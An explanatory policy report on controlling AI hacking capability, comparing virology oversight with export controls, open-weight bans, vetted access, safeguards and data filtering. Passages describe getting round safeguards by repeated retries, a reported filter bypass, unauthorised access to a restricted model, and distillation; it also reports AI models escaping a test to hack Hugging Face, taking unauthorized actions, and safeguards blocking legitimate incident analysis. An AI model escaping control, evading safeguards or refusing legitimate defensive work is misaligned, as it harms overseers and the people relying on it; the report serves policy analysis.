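The 2014 pause followed laboratory accidents rather than a publication. Government laboratories had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these incidents involved enhanced viruses, but they showed that even leading laboratories made serious errors. The main worry shifted from someone misusing a paper to a virus escaping from a laboratory, which restricting publication does nothing to prevent.

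Reviewing proposals works only if researchers and officials recognise which ones need review. Epstein found that only four proposals went through the 2017 framework in about seven years. The health department approved two with changes, funded the less risky part of another and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create the kind of pathogen the framework covered. Some may have misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same institution. If most of them were right, nearly all of the research the framework was meant to cover was never reviewed under it.

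The 2024 policy had little time to work because Trump signed his order on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect. The order defined dangerous research more broadly and promised new rules within months, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed with no new rules.

The U.S. government finally issued the rules in July 2026, in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). They prohibit federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as a more contagious agent or one that resists vaccines, if the result could do serious harm to society. A new independent body must review borderline proposals. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years.

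Much of this system was not yet in place in late 2026. The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance, and it gave research institutions until 16 January 2027 to form their own review committees. The 2025 funding suspension continues until the agencies' guidance and review procedures are in place. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will cause confusion. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the restrictions could make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*.

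The policy barely addresses publication. It suggests journals could consider stricter review for some manuscripts, and ASPR's official summary of the same title (2026) says the government does not intend to impede publishing. The policy also exempts purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign country or organisation of concern is involved. An interagency group will monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

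Like all the earlier rules, the ban depends on federal money. Institutions that take such money must report privately funded work of this kind, but the government can only encourage wholly private laboratories to follow the rules. According to the policy, stopping those laboratories' work would require a new law. The gap would be even bigger in AI, where private companies pay for most of the leading models, so a government that refused to fund dangerous training runs would have stopped very few of them.

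### Screening DNA orders

In 2018 a Canadian team published a paper on how it had used DNA from a commercial supplier to make horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believe is extinct in nature. The team wanted to develop a better vaccine. Critics said the paper made it easier to recreate smallpox. But the team's use of a supplier also suggested another control, since suppliers can check orders for dangerous DNA whether or not the instructions are public.

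DNA suppliers screen orders by comparing the requested DNA with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. US guidance on screening began in 2010 and was voluntary, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A 2024 framework required federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screened, but the 2025 executive order called for the framework to be revised or replaced.

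The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it will work when it takes full effect in October 2027:

1. A scientist with federal life sciences funding orders DNA from a certified supplier.
2. The supplier verifies the customer and screens any order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with software that a federal standards agency has tested.
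3. If the software flags the order, the supplier has to look into it, and the authorities receive a report.
4. The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory. These machines must run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised, except for limited offline use under tested conditions.

Privately funded buyers are exempt again. A supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut suppliers that screen. In June, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter in GEN (2026), and NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread abroad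 without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

DNA suppliers are in a similar position to companies that host AI models, because both can inspect a request and refuse it. An open-weight model on a private machine is more like a benchtop synthesiser. However, a synthesiser's maker can build an authorisation check into the machine and require an online connection, while a model's user can delete any check.

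### When publishing helps defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes weighing the arguments about publication by comparing how much a paper helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, counting only what each group would not have had otherwise. An attacker gains nothing from a paper they can't use or one whose contents they would have worked out anyway.

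An attacker's gain from publication is *p*₁ − *p*₀, where *p*₁ is the chance of success if the paper is public and *p*₀ is the chance if it isn't. In an invented example, publication might raise a novice's chance from 0% to 1%, a trained researcher's from 5% to 40% and a state laboratory's from 85% to 90%. The trained researcher gains the most, 35 percentage points. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone", where people are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

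The zone depends on what someone publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe note that code mainly helps less capable people, because experts could rebuild it from the paper, while weights mainly help people who can't afford to train a model. By this reasoning, publishing a minimal scaffold adds very little. *p*₁ is high because almost anyone can use one, but *p*₀ is nearly as high because almost anyone could get one elsewhere. Leading weights are also easy to use with the right hardware, but hardly anyone can reproduce them, so releasing them adds much more.

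The case for withholding research is weaker if someone else is about to release something similar. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students then built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should not use the likelihood of a rival publication as an excuse to publish, because every group could then make the same argument. They suggest asking what rule the whole field should follow. Developers of open-weight models face the same problem whenever a rival is only a few months behind.

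Publication helps defenders more when a fix exists and can spread easily, and Shevlane and Dafoe expect software and biology to differ on both. Programmers can often repair a software flaw completely within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the repair to millions of computers. But some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and there is still no vaccine for HIV. Publishing a software flaw therefore often helps defenders more than attackers, at least when the software's maker has had time to repair it, but the same may not be true of publishing a paper on a dangerous virus.

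They also warn AI researchers not to assume that their field works like computer security. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone, and a software update can't fix people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Hacking should be easier to defend against, because the weaknesses are mostly in software.

Defenders' advantage in software may be smaller than this account implies, because repairs for the PHP flaws in October 2026 were slow and may never reach many of the vulnerable systems. Unlike a report of one flaw, a scaffold can also find many. Defenders can run it on their own code, but they have to repair every important flaw it finds, while an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw.

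### How far the comparison holds

The virology disputes are most useful for showing which parts of an activity are easier to control. The table lists the closest equivalents in AI and the main differences.

| In AI | In virology | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Published method | A scaffold runs at once, while a method needs a laboratory and practice |
| Weights | Virus samples and trained staff | Anyone with the files can copy weights perfectly |
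| Computing power | Laboratories and equipment | People can rent computing power by the hour |
| Hosted access | DNA supplier | A model's host sees every request, while a supplier sees only the order |

Most of these differences make AI harder to control. A biologist who follows a published method may wait weeks to learn that it failed, and may not know why. An agent that fails gets an error message in seconds and can try again. With a cheap open-weight model, someone could test many versions of a scaffold in a day.

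Physical materials are also easier to guard than files. US laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins must report losses and infections. According to figures cited by the National Academies, about 10,000 people worked with these agents from 2004 to 2010, and the laboratories reported no thefts, one lost shipment out of 3,412 and 11 infections, none fatal. Some incidents may have gone unreported, but the record suggests that controls on samples can work for years. A thief who takes a sample still has to keep it alive and know how to use it, while people can duplicate one leaked copy of a model's weights until everyone has it.

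Hands-on skill limits what a person can do with a virology paper, much as the model's ability limits what a person can do with a scaffold. But people acquire laboratory skill slowly and can't hand it to a stranger. When a developer releases a better open-weight model, everyone who downloads it gets the extra ability the same day and can use it in every scaffold they already have.

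## What can the law reach now: weights, hosted access or scaffolding code?

US export law can reach weights that a company keeps private, but it mostly exempts anything already public, including open weights and public scaffolds. The law on hosted access is unsettled. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules to cut off access to two of Anthropic's models, and withdrew the order 18 days later. No court decided whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

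### How the export rules work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use goods, software and technology. An exporter works through four questions to find out whether something needs a licence:

1. Do the rules cover the item at all? They exempt most software and information that is already public.
2. Does the Commerce Control List, a long catalogue of sensitive items, have an entry for it? An unlisted item usually needs no licence.
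3. If the item is listed, does its entry require a licence for the country it is going to?
4. Is there a problem with the buyer or the use? Even an unlisted item may need a licence if, for example, it is going to a foreign military intelligence service.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

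BIS can also tell a single company by private letter that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has often used these "is informed" letters to stop chips and chip-making equipment from reaching particular customers in China.

Software generally counts as published if anyone can get it and pass it on, so posting it on an open website is usually enough. But BIS has made exceptions, keeping some controls on published encryption code and, since 2020, controlling online files that are ready for a 3D printer or similar machine to make the main part of a gun. The government could try to add another exception for AI, though it would have to respect the First Amendment.

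The table applies these rules to AI as they stood in December 2026.

| What someone receives | Position under US export rules |
|---|---|
| Open weights | Exempt once published |
| Closed weights | Covered, but no list entry is written for them |
| Answers from a hosted model | Disputed |
| A public scaffold | Exempt once published |
| A private scaffold | Covered, but usually needs no licence |

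### The Diffusion Rule

Until November 2026, the list did have an entry for closed weights, at least on paper. The Biden administration announced its AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it added a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. (An operation is a single addition or multiplication.)

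A common estimate of training compute is *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses 500 billion weights for each token would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 33 trillion tokens. A model the size of Qwen3.6-27B would need more than 600 trillion tokens, far more than developers normally use.

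The rule did not control open-weight models of any size, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* notes. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Brazil, but not to post them for anyone to download. *The Open Weight Paradox* criticises this exclusion for leaving most open development outside the controls.

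The threshold also didn't include gains from scaffolds. Suppose a developer trained a closed model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and a scaffold improved it as much as training with five times the compute would have. The agent would perform like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold, but its weights would have needed no licence. A government could test agents instead, but it would have to choose a scaffold and retest when better ones appeared.

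The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed the rule only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which says that the government never enforced it, so nobody knows how well a licence requirement for closed weights would have worked. Leading American developers were already keeping their best weights private for commercial reasons, so the requirement's main effect might have been on where they could put their servers.

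### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to Project Glasswing partners, as it had done with Mythos Preview in April.

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The government had learned of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says this method exposed only abilities that weaker models, including an open-weight one, already had.

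The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Its main provision, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list had over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained offline.

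The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards against the reported method. It also promised to let government testers examine important new models before release and to tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards.

The episode shows how quickly a government can cut off a hosted model. A letter to one company ended access in every country, which no order could do for weights people had already downloaded. But Anthropic could comply only by cutting off Americans too. The second letter was more practical, since a provider can check a list of approved organisations much more easily than the nationality of every user.

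Customers could also switch to another model. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, under a licence that lets anyone use it. They describe the release as a response, but Z.ai must have trained the model beforehand, so the order could have affected only its timing and marketing. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models at hacking. It could replace Fable 5 for some office work or programming, but it could not do everything Mythos 5 could in an attack.

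### Is using a hosted model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A BIS regulation also lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China or Russia.

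Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave the government a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. But the regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person. A Canadian lawyer using Fable 5 to summarise a contract needed a licence, just as a Russian intelligence officer did.

It is also unclear whether there was any export to control. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the provider doesn't transfer the technology or source code. Companies have relied for years on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

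The deemed export rules raise a similar problem. They apply when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. Harvard Law Review argues that treating an answer from Fable as a release of the model would stretch the term considerably, because users never see the model's weights, architecture or source code.

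Commerce could reply that distillation lets a rival extract some of a model's ability from its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with the way specialists can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, which the rules still exclude from deemed exports. Distillation may be a more practical way to copy a valuable ability than that comparison suggests, but it takes a very large number of answers, so the argument would better justify limits on bulk use than a ban on a foreign customer who asks ten questions a day.

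Another theory, suggested by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that a model's answer could be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. A Just Security article similarly argues that a detailed design for missile guidance is equally sensitive whether an engineer or a model wrote it. This theory could justify filters that stop a model from giving foreign users such designs. It is a weaker basis for the June order, which controlled the models as a whole and did not name any item that their answers would help someone make.

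Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that BIS needs more authority to do so. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

A lawsuit could have settled some of these questions. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a legal software company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order. Legion argued, among other things, that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

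Like the encryption cases of the 1990s, this one ended without a final ruling on the government's power. The department has not given up its position. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government could therefore send a similar letter to another company. A company challenging it might lose weeks of business before a court ruled, which gives it a strong reason to negotiate instead.

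### Testing by agreement

Ten days before the June order, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe it as a 30-day review of a new model's hacking ability before release, with a detailed framework due by 1 August. The executive order disclaimed any power to license models. The August framework reportedly exempts American developers' open-weight models.

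If so, the exemption covers the releases that most need early testing, since a developer can't recall published weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the review should cover open-weight models and that the government should ban any model that fails. It rejects the objection that users can strip the safeguards from open models, because people can sometimes remove them from closed models too. But a closed model's provider can respond when that happens.

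Voluntary agreements can still restrict access. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer said it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the administration had extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A company might agree to such a request partly because it just saw the government shut down a competitor's product.

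State laws add duties for large developers but don't restrict who may use a model. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in 2027. These laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

### The November chip rule

BIS put its next major control on computing power. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Data centres have to investigate their customers' identity and ownership.

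The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. BIS also exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

This has a firmer legal basis than the June order, because a chip is a physical object that someone has to ship. BIS can put conditions on the shipment without arguing that renting out computing time is an export. The rule still affects remote use, since a data centre that wants the chips has to consider who will use them.

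The rule is meant to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models. If it works, the open-weight lag will grow, and the open models available for scaffolds at any given date will be weaker than they would have been without the rule. But the rule doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded, which better scaffolds can still improve.

### The EU's treatment of open models

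The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers but has no general requirement for a licence to export or release a model. It covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence can skip some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

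The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, test the models against misuse and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can ask developers to restrict or withdraw a model and fine developers that refuse.

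The Act can therefore make an open-weight developer test a model before release, which the American framework reportedly doesn't call for from American developers. Withdrawing the model would achieve much less once people had downloaded the weights.

### Could a government ban open-weight models?

Khawam (2026), a former State Department lawyer, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The chip rule targets one possible chokepoint, the computing power needed for training. Another is the period between training and publication, when one company still has the only copies. That company's home government is in the best position to act then.

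That gives China considerable influence over open-weight models. It already requires a security assessment and registration before a company offers an AI service to the public, and more than 700 models had completed registration by the end of 2025. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) also mentions reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on new open weights. Uren thinks Beijing will become less willing to allow open releases as the models become more dangerous.

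*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. An American ban could take at least two forms that would work very differently.

A US ban on publication could stop developers in the United States from posting their weights, but Z.ai and Moonshot could carry on. Tech Policy Press quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who objects that people share published weights worldwide within minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. His objection seems right about weights already in circulation, but it is less convincing about the next American model, which nobody can share until the developer releases it or someone steals it.

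A ban on use would be meant to keep Chinese models out of the United States. Export rules are poorly suited to this because an American who downloads GLM-5.3 is importing it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, were both possible responses to distillation by Chinese companies. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List could make it harder for the company to get chips, but wouldn't by itself stop Americans from downloading its models.

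Sanctions could reach more dealings with a company, but Harvard Law Review notes that the main sanctions law protects "informational materials", and whether model weights qualify is an open question. An existing executive order on foreign technology that threatens American communications networks might fit better, since it was designed for imports. Even then, the government would have trouble finding people who ran a banned model on their own machines, so a ban would mostly affect companies with legal departments and public customers.

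Those companies have reasons to oppose broad limits. In July, rogue OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models. Uren writes that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which kept its data private, and the model helped it examine more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Palantir, an American defence contractor, has also encouraged customers to use open-weight models so that they can "control their fate".

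Other companies would gain from a ban because free models take their customers. Uren cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration who said leading AI companies or their allies lobby for one every few months. The companies may also have sincere safety concerns.

Export licences for open models would have similar drawbacks to a ban. Another Just Security article argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a model, which would destroy open access. It also points out that export controls do little about misuse at home. An American criminal could still use a model that the developer was forbidden to send abroad.

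### Are weights speech?

Any American limit on publishing weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, distinguishes weights from source code, which programmers use to explain ideas to each other. Weights function mainly as instructions for a machine, and people can't learn a developer's ideas by reading them.

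An opposing article in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to protection as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. On that view, the government would have to meet the strictest constitutional test before restricting them. The argument has some force for a model trained to express a particular viewpoint. It is harder to apply when a developer publishes weights mainly so that others can run the program. The text a model produces is also separate from the weights that produce it.

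Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections anyway. The withdrawn opinion in *Bernstein* suggests what these might be, since it criticised the encryption rules for vague standards and for lacking firm deadlines and court review. A weights rule could specify which abilities require a licence, give officials 30 days to decide and let a judge review a refusal. These protections would make a rule easier to defend in court but slower to change when models improve.

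### Could a rule cover scaffolds?

No US export rule specifically targets AI agent scaffolds, but one entry on the Commerce Control List might cover a few. It applies to software specially designed to create, control or deliver "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or run commands. A company that built a private scaffold for breaking into networks might need a licence to sell it abroad.

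The entry would not cover mini-swe-agent because it is a general tool, even though someone could use it for hacking. The entry would also normally not cover a scaffold built for hacking if its developer published the code. The EU's AI Act can apply stricter rules to an agent used for a purpose such as screening job applicants, but it mostly exempts open-source scaffold code on its own.

BIS could try to remove the exemption for published scaffolds, as it did for gun files. But the gun rule applies to a file that is ready to make a specific part, while the same scaffold can repair main.py or search a stranger's server for flaws, depending on the model and the user's instructions. A rule broad enough to cover that scaffold would cover nearly every agent.

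A rule limited to scaffolds that find security flaws would be narrower, but it would affect defenders first. It could cover the systems that DARPA paid teams to publish and the open-source framework Provos used to find flaws in widely used software. An attacker could avoid the rule by adding a page of English instructions to a general coding agent. To close that gap, the government would have to control the instructions too, which are much more clearly speech than weights are. Under Rozenshtein's distinction, even the scaffold's source code has a stronger claim to protection as speech than the model it runs.

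Checking users would also take a lot of work, even for one free project. About 212,000 people had starred the Hermes scaffold on GitHub within five months of its release. If each of them needed a five-minute identity check, that would take nearly 18,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work for one person. Many volunteer developers would probably stop publishing rather than run the checks. Foreign projects such as Moonshot's Kimi CLI would remain available, and anyone with a coding agent could ask it to write a replacement.

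The government has a better chance of controlling a scaffold that is still private. If a company built one that greatly improved every model's hacking ability, BIS could send the company an "is informed" letter before it shared the code with anyone abroad. Officials would have to know about the scaffold in advance, and the company would have to keep it secret. Anthropic was trying to keep Claude Code's source private when it leaked in March 2026, and copies spread across GitHub within hours.

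## Which release controls still work, and how should they be set?

Controls that keep a model's weights on its developer's servers still work, though none works completely. A user can use any scaffold with a hosted model, but the provider sees the requests and can block them, close the account or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights gives up these powers permanently, and removing dangerous training data first makes up for only part of the loss. Before releasing a model, a developer has to allow for scaffolds that nobody has written yet, with a much larger allowance if it plans to publish the weights.

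### Keeping a model internal

If a developer gives outsiders no access to its model, they can't use it with free scaffolds. This works as long as the developer can control its own staff and agents and no rival releases an equally capable model.

Both conditions can fail. Inside the company, the model still runs in scaffolds that let it act. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes incidents in which models were deliberately run without their usual hacking safeguards for a test. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job.

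Competition is the other weak point of release controls. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi criticises Anthropic for no longer promising to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has already released one. Anthropic has still held models back voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

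Withholding a model completely also has a drawback for security. Outside defenders can't use the model to search their own software for flaws, so they get no head start unless the company does the searching for them.

### Guarding the weights against theft

Every other limit on a closed model depends on keeping the weights secure, since none of them applies to a stolen copy. A thief may not need the company's scaffold, as Claude Opus 5.5 fixed bugs almost as well in the public scaffold mini-swe-agent as in Anthropic's own Claude Code. Better public scaffolds will also make a stolen copy more capable.

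The size of the weight files makes them somewhat harder to steal. Forkast puts the weights of Kimi K3 at 1.4 terabytes. If a closed model's weights are about as large, copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about three hours. If the company limited outgoing traffic to a thousandth of that speed, copying would take 130 days, which gives security staff much longer to notice. This limit would not stop an employee from leaving with the weights on a disk. Running a model of that size also requires a lot of expensive hardware, so the most likely thieves are states and well-funded groups.

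Even perfect security protects an ability only until someone else publishes a model that has it. Published models took about four to seven months to match the hacking ability of the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026.

### Vetted access

Anthropic has kept the two levels of access it introduced in June, with Fable for everyone and Mythos for approved organisations. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that do security work or biomedical research can now apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

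Restricting a model to approved users works if the provider can recognise legitimate applicants and those users don't share their access. Free scaffolds mostly help, because defenders can run the restricted model in whichever scaffold is best at finding flaws, and the provider can still see their calls to the model.

The second condition failed almost immediately. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that an unauthorised group had been using Mythos Preview since its release just over two weeks earlier. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company. The group had not used the model for attacks, but it still had access at the time of the report.

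More approved users mean more chances of a leak like this. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations have the preview. If each has a 0.1% chance per month of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one intrusion in a month is 1 − 0.999^150, or about 14%. With 1,500 organisations, it is 78%. But a very short list leaves out many of the people who maintain important software, and the provider can tolerate some leaks because it can cut off any intruder it discovers.

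### Hosted access with safeguards

Safeguards on a public model have to catch dangerous requests without making the model useless for ordinary work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how the company tried to do this in June by having a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer queries that touched on certain risky topics. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes caught harmless requests, but they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

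A scaffold can make an attack on these safeguards more persistent by automatically retrying requests that the model refuses. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers tried again a few times and it complied.

Retrying is riskier against a hosted model. Fable 5 returned after the June shutdown with a new filter that blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). If exactly 1% of attempts got through, each independently, a scaffold that tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider closed the account after five attempts, the chance would be only about 5%. The attacker could open more accounts, but that takes time and leaves more traces.

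Filters can also fail in ways their makers didn't expect. The UK AI Security Institute found that one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier, but it has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic considered Fable 5 too dangerous to release without safeguards, so the public version would carry much the same danger if users could easily get round them.

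Hosted access therefore relies on the provider noticing and repairing failures. Providers can do this even when attackers use an elaborate scaffold. In autumn 2025, for example, Anthropic disrupted a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that had built such a scaffold around Claude Code.

### Removing dangerous training data: Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that wants to publish weights can try to leave the dangerous ability out of them. Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training.

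During that training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

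Moonshot then compared the model with a version trained without the removal. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts at each task to make the program run code the agent chooses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's score for a rival open-weight model.

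| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57 points over K3, and with it the model still gained 48. Moonshot prevented about a sixth of the increase. (The test is easier than ExploitBench, on which Kimi K3 took none of 41 flaws to full control.)

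A scaffold might make up the difference just by allowing more attempts. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, a model that solved 81% of tasks in three attempts would solve about 94% in five. The real gain would be smaller, but anyone with the weights can keep trying as long as they can pay for the computing.

Removing data can work much better in other fields. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several small models from scratch after removing text on dual-use biology from the training data. One version of their filter flagged documents that contained listed technical terms, then used a small classifier to judge some of them. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated ability.

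O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biology text, whereas earlier safeguards for open-weight models usually failed within a few hundred steps. But the models could use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt. A scaffold with a search tool does this routinely, so a person might restore much of the missing ability without changing the weights. None of the defences the researchers tested withstood a combination of further training and added information.

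The researchers suspect that filtering works best for precise facts found in a small share of documents. Hacking doesn't fit that description well, because much of it relies on the same skills as ordinary programming. Moonshot also started from Kimi K3, so filtering could not undo what K3 had already learned.

### Copying through a model's answers

Hosted access keeps a model's weights private but doesn't prevent distillation, the training of another model on the first one's answers. If the developer of the second model publishes its weights, everyone gets part of the first model's ability without its safeguards. The original provider can close the accounts used for distillation, but it can't withdraw the published weights, and anyone can add a free scaffold to the second model.

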